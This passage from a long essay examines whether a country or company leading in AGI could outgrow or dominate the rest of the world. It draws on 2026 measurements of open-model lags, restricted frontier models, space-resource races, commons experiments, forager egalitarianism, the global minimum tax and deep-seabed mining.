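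The leader has to start with more than half of world output, since otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter today. Davidson thinks it could reach about 70%, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Eight times a quarter is more than 100%, so the comparison only works for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3 and give the United States about 73% of world output. Britain started from a much smaller share, which makes the precedent weaker. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

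A bloc that outgrew everybody else could also split. If 51 people out of 100 outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this risk would restrain a single country, because its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away.

### What slows a leader down

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that the leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy it, steal it or take it apart. He says the Chinese company behind the AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied American training methods and improved on them. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included one graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier for others to build.

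Trade would spread technology too. If American companies had the best AI, they would want to sell its services wherever there were workers and factories, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Davidson tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also make such an effort.

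One reader of his argument expects leaks to stop when they matter most. If AI systems did nearly all the research inside one data centre, very few people would know the secrets, and a foreign intelligence service would have almost nobody to recruit.

The leader also depends on other countries' factories. A country that stopped trading would have to reinvent the work of companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It would regain its earlier output in about 19 months if its economy doubled every year, or in about seven weeks if it doubled every month. Faster growth therefore reduces what other countries can gain by withholding their goods.

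Machines and buildings are harder to multiply than software. Davidson considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he estimated that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, so the same growth would take more than eight years. Rivals would probably have equally good AI long before then. He later added that the company might have much better AI than he had assumed, which makes fast doubling more plausible. He still thinks it is possible but unlikely that the company would overtake the rest of the world, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

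Nuclear weapons can protect a country that has fallen far behind. If it can launch 500 warheads and the leader's defences stop 99% of them, five still get through. In the earlier two-bloc calculation, a bloc with a 95% chance of winning would accept an equal split if war cost it 4.5 years of world output, and a nuclear war might cost that much. Much better AI could weaken this protection by finding submarines or intercepting more missiles. If defences stopped 99.99% of the 500 warheads, an average of 0.05 would get through.

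Deterrence also works better against invasion than against growth. A government might credibly threaten nuclear war to defend its own territory, but it would hardly be believed if it made the same threat because another country was building robots faster or had sent machines to an asteroid. Davidson leaves out the possibility that rivals would attack to stop a country from outgrowing them, so his argument describes what a leading country could do if its rivals didn't attack.

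### The gaps in 2026

Some companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The gap between these and the best closed models roughly measures how quickly a capability spreads. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

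| Published | Subject of the comparison | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 only (CAISI) | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack skills (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
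| October 2026 | Cyberattack skills (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and on simulated attacks on whole computer networks. One network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do against a well-guarded target.

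The lag AISI measured had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is nearer the old range, but the two organisations use different tests, so the lag may not have widened again. AISI also warned that open models might not soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Even for general capability, the size of the lag is uncertain. Epoch AI put the four-month gap of May 2026 at 8 points on its index. It also reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. Private tests tend to show a larger gap than public ones, nearly twice as large in one comparison. A gap may also not show up on a single test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored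 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On Epoch AI's combined cyber index, the same model was 6 to 7 months behind.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Leads between individual models have become shorter. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Some of these changes mean little. In one version of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a gap far smaller than the margin of error on either score. A company can also replace its own model at the top, so companies may lead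 for longer than models do.

If these lags carried over to a useful resource that doubled every four months, a lead of 4 to 7 months would give the leader 2 to 3.4 times as much as its followers. The strong bloc in the earlier coalition sums had five times the strength of each rival, which would take a lead of a little over nine months. That is longer than the average American lead over China but shorter than the longest.

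### Models that outsiders can't use

These comparisons mostly cover models that companies have released, and companies increasingly keep their strongest systems for selected users. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). Hours later, Anthropic said the government had approved a limited release of Mythos 5, two weeks after effectively banning it. OpenAI said it expected wider access within weeks and didn't want such vetting to become the norm.

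Access to some models is still limited. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, as the same underlying model. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations it has verified.

Other models never leave the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reports the concerns of more than two dozen sources. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relays the report, the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. This claim rests largely on unnamed employees, but there is some outside evidence. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with help from a research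 version of Claude, and according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), volunteers who maintain proof-checking software verified it.

Both companies still release models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. But the employees described discussions about keeping future models inside the laboratories, which would make leads much harder to measure. Suppose the best public model is four months ahead of its rivals, and its developer has a private model that is another eight months ahead. At a doubling time of four months, the real ratio is 8 instead of 2. Rivals may have private models too, so the public gap could overstate or understate the real one.

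Restricting access to a model also slows copying, because competitors can't train their own systems on its answers. Safety measures that keep dangerous tools away from criminals may therefore lengthen the lead of the tools' owner.

### Unclaimed sunlight

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that a country with a temporary lead could use that lead to take most of the rest. If each country could take only a share of the solar system equal to its share of world output, the race wouldn't make the leader relatively larger, but it could make the lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output would normally lose ground once technology stopped improving and the others caught up. If it had already taken 90% of the sunlight, the others would lack the energy to catch up.

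The leader might also take more than its proportional share, because a small head start could be very expensive to make up. Suppose a company spends $500 million on robots that mine asteroids and turn them into solar collectors, which power more mining, and that the operation doubles every eight months. After four years it would be 64 times its original size, so a rival starting then would have to spend $32 billion at once to match it, if rockets could lift that much equipment.

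The same doubling would make the race hard to notice in time. Four years before the company finished, it would have built less than 2% of its collectors. Asteroid miners need solar panels anyway, so an inspector might mistake the project for an ordinary mining business. Collectors close to the Sun could also cast shadows on those farther out, so a latecomer might lose sunlight that it was already using.

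Davidson leaves open whether such a race would have a single winner. Other governments could see the danger and insist on joining early, or shoot at the equipment while there was little of it. The practical difficulty for an equal-share rule is that it would be easiest to enforce when hardly anyone could point to a breach.

### When attack is easier than defence

An actor eight times as strong as each of its rivals may be safe, dominant or neither, depending on how much force an attacker needs to overcome a defender. Suppose one bloc has a strength of 8, nine rivals have 1 each, and an attacker wins only if its strength exceeds the amount needed to overcome the defender.

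| Strength an attacker needs, compared with the defender's | Rivals who must unite to be safe from the leader | Rivals who must unite to defeat the leader at home |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much | 3 | more than all 9 |
| The same | 8 | 9 |
| A third as much | more than all 9 | 3 |

Real wars are less certain than this, and Hirshleifer's condition for a lasting balance would also matter. But the table shows a difficulty with shared enforcement. When defence is easy, any three rivals can protect what they already have, but all nine together can't retake an asteroid that the leader has occupied and fortified. When attack is easy, three rivals could destroy the leader, but the leader could also destroy all nine, so everybody has reason to strike first, like Fearon's gunslingers.

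To dominate at either extreme, an enforcer needs much more than eight times each rival's strength. When defence is easiest, it needs more than 27 times each rival's strength to defeat all nine at home. When attack is easiest, it needs at least 27 times to be safe if they all attack. If strength doubles every four months, a 27-fold advantage is a lead of about 19 months, longer than any gap Epoch AI has measured between leading models or between the United States and China.

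The balance between cyberattack and defense is already shifting, though nobody is sure which way. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, and the published code showed where the flaws were. A defender with better AI can find and repair flaws before anyone else knows about them. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but the owner of the best model could equally use those months to attack.

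The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives both sides of this dispute. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says tools that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. If the critic is right, spreading AI widely would help a coalition keep up with a leader but also expose its weakest members.

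Between star systems, defenders probably have a large advantage once they are established. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its fastest weapon needs another century to arrive. The attacker has to guess what the defender will have built over those 200 years, then wait another century to learn whether the attack worked. The defender can use all the energy of its own star locally. One rough guess is that the defender would need only a fifth as much energy as the attacker, or perhaps a twentieth.

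If the figure is a fifth, more than five equal neighbours would have to spend everything to evict one squatter. Even if it is a twentieth, someone who had bought a thousand stars could overwhelm an isolated owner. New settlements would be much easier to take, because for the first few decades they would have few collectors and little to fight with. An enforcer that arrived later would have to fight its way in, which is one reason to put one on the first probe.

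## Whether groups restrain their strongest members

A leader may be able to beat any one rival but not all of them together. The rivals' combined strength protects equal shares only if they use it, and the theory of coalition enforcement gives reasons why they might or might not. Evidence of how groups without a ruler have behaved comes from laboratory experiments, hunter-gatherer bands and two international agreements that countries are arguing over now.

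### Shared pools in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim that agreements need an enforcer. They let some groups talk, some fine their members, and some do both.

In the basic game, eight people receive tokens each round and decide how many to put into a shared pool, much as fishermen decide how long to spend on a shared lake. A token kept out of the pool earns 5 cents. If the group puts in *X* tokens altogether, the pool pays out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, which the players divide in proportion to what each put in. Compared with leaving the pool alone, the group gains

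18*X* − 0.25*X*²

The group's gain is largest, at 324 cents, when the players put in 36 tokens in total. But a player who adds a token keeps all of its earnings and bears only part of the damage. If all eight think only of themselves, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the gain drops to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens the gain is zero.

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarises several series of these experiments. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each and couldn't communicate got 37% of the maximum, close to the prediction. With 25 tokens each, players could do more damage, and they ended up slightly worse off than if nobody had touched the pool. The table covers the 25-token groups.

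| What the players could do | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing except choose their tokens | −3% |
| Talk face to face before each round | 62% |
| Pay to fine one another | 39% |
| Talk once, then fine | 85% |
| Write their own agreement, with fines | 93% |
| Write an agreement, but failed to reach one | 56% |

Players kept most of their promises. When they suspected a cheat, they complained, and the cheat often went back to the agreed number. They also paid fees of 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from someone else. On the standard assumption that people care only about their own earnings, every row should instead look like the prediction for selfish players. Promises weren't binding, and anyone who paid to fine a cheat bore the whole cost of a benefit that everyone shared.

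Fines alone did little good, because the fees and fines used up everything the group had gained. Even when groups had talked once, fees and fines reduced their result from 85% to 69%. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a similar result from a later experiment, in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens.

The 93% comes from four groups of experienced players, who broke their own agreements 4% of the time. Two other groups had the same opportunity but didn't agree on anything. Six groups is a small sample. The groups that reached an agreement may also have been more cooperative to begin with, so the gap between 93% and 56% probably overstates the effect of the agreements.

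Hobbes could also point out that these experiments had an enforcer. The experimenters' computer reported what players had invested and collected every fine. Nobody could refuse to pay, or seize the pool and keep the others out. The results are therefore good evidence that people will pay to punish a cheat when punishment is certain to work, but very little evidence about what happens when a cheat is strong enough to ignore it.

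Ostrom's field evidence has a similar limit. She cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, in which farmers who ran their own systems of mud, rock and sticks grew more than farmers on government systems built of concrete and iron. When governments nationalised forests that villagers had managed, they often lacked the staff to guard them, and everyone took what they could. These cases show that a central enforcer may manage resources badly. But the successful groups tended to be permanent neighbours with a long-term stake in the resource, and they lived in states with police and courts. Ostrom herself wanted larger bodies to settle conflicts and manage global resources. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, a later survey of the field, leaves open the theoretical questions of how a group's size and the differences between its members affect cooperation, both of which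 apply to a coalition of unequal countries.

### Hired punishers and misdirected fines

Some later experiments used a designated punisher. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the common good* (2012), Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski let people choose between fining cheats themselves and paying in advance for a common punisher. Most chose the common punisher, even though they had to pay for it when nobody cheated, but only when it also fined people who contributed to the common project and not to the punisher's upkeep. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (2011), Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman ran a similar game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers and gave one person in each group the power to fine. Farmers contributed more when they had elected that person than when the experimenters had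 chosen someone at random.

These results favour an appointed enforcer over many amateur ones, and an elected enforcer over an imposed one. Neither experiment tested the danger that worries critics of a dominant enforcer, because the enforcer could not refuse to leave office.

Players sometimes fine cooperators too. Ostrom found that a few players who had been fined took "blind revenge" on those who had invested little in the pool, assuming these were the people who had fined them. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter 2008) found that punishing cooperators can be common. Groups of four in 16 cities around the world played the same game, contributing to a joint project for ten rounds, and a player could spend one token to take three from another. In some cities, players fined shirkers only slightly more readily than people who had contributed at least as much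 as the player fining them. Average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Players punished cooperators more often where people had less trust in the rule of law.

If everyone can punish, the strongest can punish those who try to uphold the rule. The most relevant laboratory study for equal shares is probably *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace, 2010), in which some players' fines did moderately more damage than others'. These groups cooperated about as well as groups of equals with the same average power to punish, but the stronger players fined more often and earned more.

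*The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50. The extra cooperation clearly outweighed the cost of the fines only in the longer games, because fines were rarely needed once players expected them.

### Bands that kept their leaders down

Hunter-gatherer bands had no outside enforcer. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm 1993), an anthropologist's survey of 48 societies, argues that many small societies are equal because followers band together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. Teaching notes on Boehm's work from SIUE, a university in Illinois, list the followers' methods, which start with cool greetings, gossip and ridicule. If a bossy leader persists, people disobey him, shun him, or pack up at night and leave him behind. As a last resort, they expel or kill him.

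A group could carry out the killing together. The anthropologist Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of southern Africa, recorded the case of /Twi, who had killed several people. The others ambushed him in daylight and shot him with poisoned arrows until, as one of them put it, he looked like a porcupine. After he died, the women and men all stabbed the body with spears so that everybody shared responsibility.

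Other anthropologists attribute the equality to how the bands lived. A family that moves camp every few weeks can't accumulate much, and nobody can control the supply of scattered food. On this view, the bands had little to fight over and could easily leave, so the vigilance Boehm describes mattered less. Boehm replies that egalitarian behaviour turns up in a wide variety of places, including some where these conditions don't hold. But he accepts that it had limits, and in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Christopher Boehm*, he says people kept the strong down very predictably "as long as hunting bands remained mobile". McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, place foraging societies on a scale from strong to weak egalitarianism. Societies at the weak end have no real political hierarchy but are less equal in other ways.

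Weapons may have made the coalition work. James Woodburn's *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) describes how the Hadza of Tanzania, whose men all own bows and poisoned arrows, know that anyone they offend could shoot them in their sleep or ambush them on a hunt. A strong man has no real defence against this. If a bully has made enemies of ten adults, and each has a 10% chance of killing him in any year, he has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving one year and about a 0.5% chance of surviving five. If guards cut each enemy's chance to 0.1%, he would have a 95% chance of surviving five years, and the ridicule would stop mattering to him as well.

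It's hard to say how much of the equality came from weapons alone. Subordinate chimpanzees sometimes gang up on a dominant male, so coalitions can form without weapons. People in early farming states had weapons and still ended up under kings, who had granaries, walls and paid soldiers, and farmers couldn't walk away from their fields. Weapons seem to have restrained strong men only where those men had to sleep among the people they bullied.

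A ruler with loyal robots would be better guarded than any king, unless cheap new weapons made a single angry person dangerous again.

### A tax that other countries can collect

The global minimum tax is a good modern test, because its designers had to get about 140 governments of very unequal strength to enforce a rule on one another. Since 2021 most of the world's governments have agreed in principle that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. The rules come from negotiations run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and there is no world tax office to collect the money.

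Suppose a company group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The group is $10 million short of the minimum. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) sets out who may collect this. The low-tax country can do so itself, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based may charge the $10 million under the "income inclusion rule". If that country does nothing either, other countries where the group operates may collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule", the backstop. (The real sum is a little smaller, because the rules exempt some income in proportion to payroll and physical assets.)

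The company pays $15 million whichever country acts, so the low-tax country attracts nobody by holding out. It can either collect the full $15 million or collect $5 million and let another country take the rest. This is much cleverer than the fines in the laboratory, because the punisher keeps the money instead of paying to punish.

The Pillar 2 minimum tax has worked on the countries it was aimed at. More than 60 countries had put it into effect by August 2026. Citing the *Financial Times*, Speck (2026) reports in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that the well-known tax havens Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls from it, although some people there had feared that companies would leave. Speck wonders whether havens will compete by other means, such as generous subsidies. Noncompliance is also fairly easy to detect, because large companies already keep audited accounts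 and must file a standard return that tax authorities exchange.

The United States helped negotiate the global minimum tax deal in 2021, but Congress never enacted it. By 2025 other countries were close to using the backstop on American companies. A bill in Congress would have raised taxes on investors from countries that did so, much as the laboratory players fined people for cooperating. In June 2025 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies, and the US Treasury asked Congress to drop the threat. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official reason is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits firmly enough.

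Turning this into rules took another six months. A temporary protection for American groups ran out at the end of 2025, some EU members were still objecting in December, and the tariff dispute continued in the background, according to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*. On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to the "side-by-side" package. Its main exemption, set out in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), frees groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule if they are based in a country with a strong enough tax system of its own. RSM, an accounting network, notes that only the United States qualified then. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

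American groups still have to pay domestic top-up taxes. In the example, an American company would still pay the full $15 million if the low-tax country had such a tax. If it didn't, no other country could collect the missing $10 million under the global rules, though the United States would apply its own tax on foreign profits, which averages high-tax and low-tax countries together. A haven that dropped its top-up tax to attract American companies would collect a third as much on each dollar of profit, so it would gain only if the profits booked there more than tripled. It also can't drop the tax for American companies alone, because other countries recognise a top-up tax only if it applies to all groups alike. The OECD plans to finish a review by 2029 that will look for profits moving to places without the tax.

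The FACT Coalition's *Under U.S. Pressure, OECD Agrees to Deal Allowing Continued Tax Abuse* calls the exemption a "regrettable setback". The OECD says the package preserves what the minimum tax has achieved and protects poorer countries' right to be the first to tax income earned on their territory. Both could be right. The minimum still applies wherever a host country collects it, but other countries can no longer collect it from an American company when the host doesn't.

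Governments are still implementing the deal. In September 2026 the OECD published guidance that stops countries from counting a tax toward the minimum if it is designed to apply only to groups that would otherwise face that minimum. Ireland's Finance Bill adopts this guidance and the American exemption, which it backdates to January, but keeps the Irish top-up tax for American groups (The Legal 500, *Irish Finance Bill*, 2026). Lawyers expect the bill to pass before the end of the year.

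The United States, the strongest member, left the global minimum tax in place but negotiated an exemption from the part that others could enforce against it, on terms that no tax haven could have obtained. The case for the American position is that the United States had a minimum tax on foreign profits before the global one existed, and a country that already does roughly what a rule requires isn't an ordinary cheat. But the other members had no chance to test whether the United States was cheating.

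### Minerals that belong to everybody

The deep seabed is the closest thing on Earth to unclaimed space. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has about 170 parties, seabed minerals beyond any country's jurisdiction are "the common heritage of mankind", and no state may claim them. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, licenses mining and is supposed to share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard for the needs of developing countries.

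Any equal division of space faces the problem that two areas of the same size may differ enormously in value. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a rule that solves this for seabed mining. A company that wants to mine metal-rich nodules has to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then picks one half to hold back for developing countries or its own mining enterprise. Since the company doesn't know which half it will lose, it has good reason to divide the area fairly. Negotiators weakened other parts of the scheme in 1994, including obligations to hand over technology, largely to win over the rich countries, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

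The United States relies on its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Congress included a small tax in that law to build a fund for sharing with other countries, but the tax lapsed after ten years, before any commercial mining had taken place. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to speed up licensing in international waters. The agency says mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, which a country may exercise with "reasonable regard" for others.

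Most of the American applications date from the past year and a half. Alberts and Alegría calculate in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that, in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, the areas for which companies have sought or received US rights equal about half of what the Authority has designated for mining. Some of these areas overlap with the Authority's existing contracts, and others with the areas it reserves to benefit developing countries. No other country is known to accept such applications unilaterally.

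Nobody has started commercial seabed mining anywhere, and the American process still has several steps to go. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is furthest along. NOAA has certified one of its applications to explore, and on 30 September conservation groups sued over that decision, complaining that the agency had published none of the relevant documents (for their side, see Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company has also filed a combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit. NOAA had aimed to decide whether to certify it by the end of October, but in November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next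 Month* (2026)). According to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), certification would lead to an environmental review and another round of public comments before any permit. A NOAA official has told an industry conference in Japan to expect the first permit within 12 months, according to amandavandyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a newsletter that supports the industry.

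The other countries have done little to stop this. Forty-six have called for a pause on deep-sea mining, mostly because of the possible harm to ocean life and the lack of agreed rules, and the Authority still hasn't finished its own mining code. The most immediate obstacle is a lawsuit by conservation groups in an American court. That gives some support to the view that liberal institutions can restrain the strong, but the suit is about public documents and the ocean environment, and winning it wouldn't give any other country a share of the minerals.

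Treaty members have some leverage they haven't used. The Metals Company tested its collector from a ship belonging to Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor, and the company says it may use existing processing plants overseas. Governments in those countries could forbid their firms to take part, and their customers could refuse the metal. Neither measure would be much of a threat to a country with robot ships and its own refineries.

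The United States never joined the treaty, so calling it a cheat would be unfair. Some lawyers think the common-heritage rule binds it anyway under customary law, but American officials disagree. But an equal-share guarantee would have to hold even against those who never signed it.

### Which conditions would survive AGI

| Case | Were members close in strength? | Could others see a breach? | Did members keep dealing with one another? |
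|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pools | Yes, by design | Yes, from the computer's reports | Yes, round after round |
| Hunter-gatherer bands | Roughly, given their weapons | Yes, in a small camp | Yes, unless someone left |
| Global minimum tax | No | Mostly, from company returns | Yes, every tax year |
| Deep seabed | No | Yes, from public applications | Only partly, since the US can license mining alone |

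Violations of the minimum tax were easy to detect and the countries involved dealt with each other repeatedly, yet the strongest member still escaped part of it. That suggests a group's ability to restrain its strongest member depends heavily on how close the members are in strength. Four cases can't prove this, and the two modern ones involve the same country under the same president, whose predecessor had supported the minimum tax. Anthropologists may also overcount successes, because a band that fell permanently under a strongman would no longer be classed as egalitarian.

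Closeness in strength is the condition most in doubt after AGI. The leading companies and the largest countries may stay within a few months of one another in AI capability, as they have recently, and a coalition among them would then somewhat resemble the laboratory groups. An ordinary person or a small country would be far weaker. If near-equals restrain only one another, they will probably share resources fairly only among themselves.

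AGI could make violations easier or harder to detect. AI inspectors could read far more records than any tax authority can, and a good telescope could spot large machines in space, but software is much easier to hide than a mining ship. Repeated dealings would probably last as long as several powers remained on Earth, but they would end if one power could win outright, and between galaxies they would be too slow to matter.

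The cases also suggest that restraint depends on how much the strong need the rest, a condition the table leaves out. The bully in a band needed other people to hunt with him. The part of the minimum tax that survived applies to profits American companies earn in countries that can tax them there. Other countries cannot tax a seabed mining operation unless its ship or metal comes into port. AGI would make whoever owned the best machines less dependent on other people.

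The designers of an equal-share rule could still borrow from the minimum tax by letting any member confiscate whatever part of a cheat's excess holdings it could reach and keep some of the proceeds. If a company held twice its permitted computing power and 40% of its machines stood in other countries, those countries could seize that 40%, which would remove most of the excess. Each country would profit by acting, so none would have to be shamed into helping. But the reward would tempt governments to accuse innocent companies, so the rule would need evidence as hard to dispute as a tax return. It would also fail against a company that had moved its machines out of every member's reach, for example to an asteroid.

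None of these arrangements tried to make shares fully equal. Laboratory players kept whatever they earned. Foragers shared meat and refused to take orders, but even the most egalitarian societies anthropologists have studied are unequal in some respects. The minimum tax leaves the money with whichever government collects it, so Bermuda may gain more from it than a poor country with few multinationals. The seabed treaty comes closest, because it would share mining proceeds among countries and favour the poorer ones, but the Authority has had no mining revenue to share.
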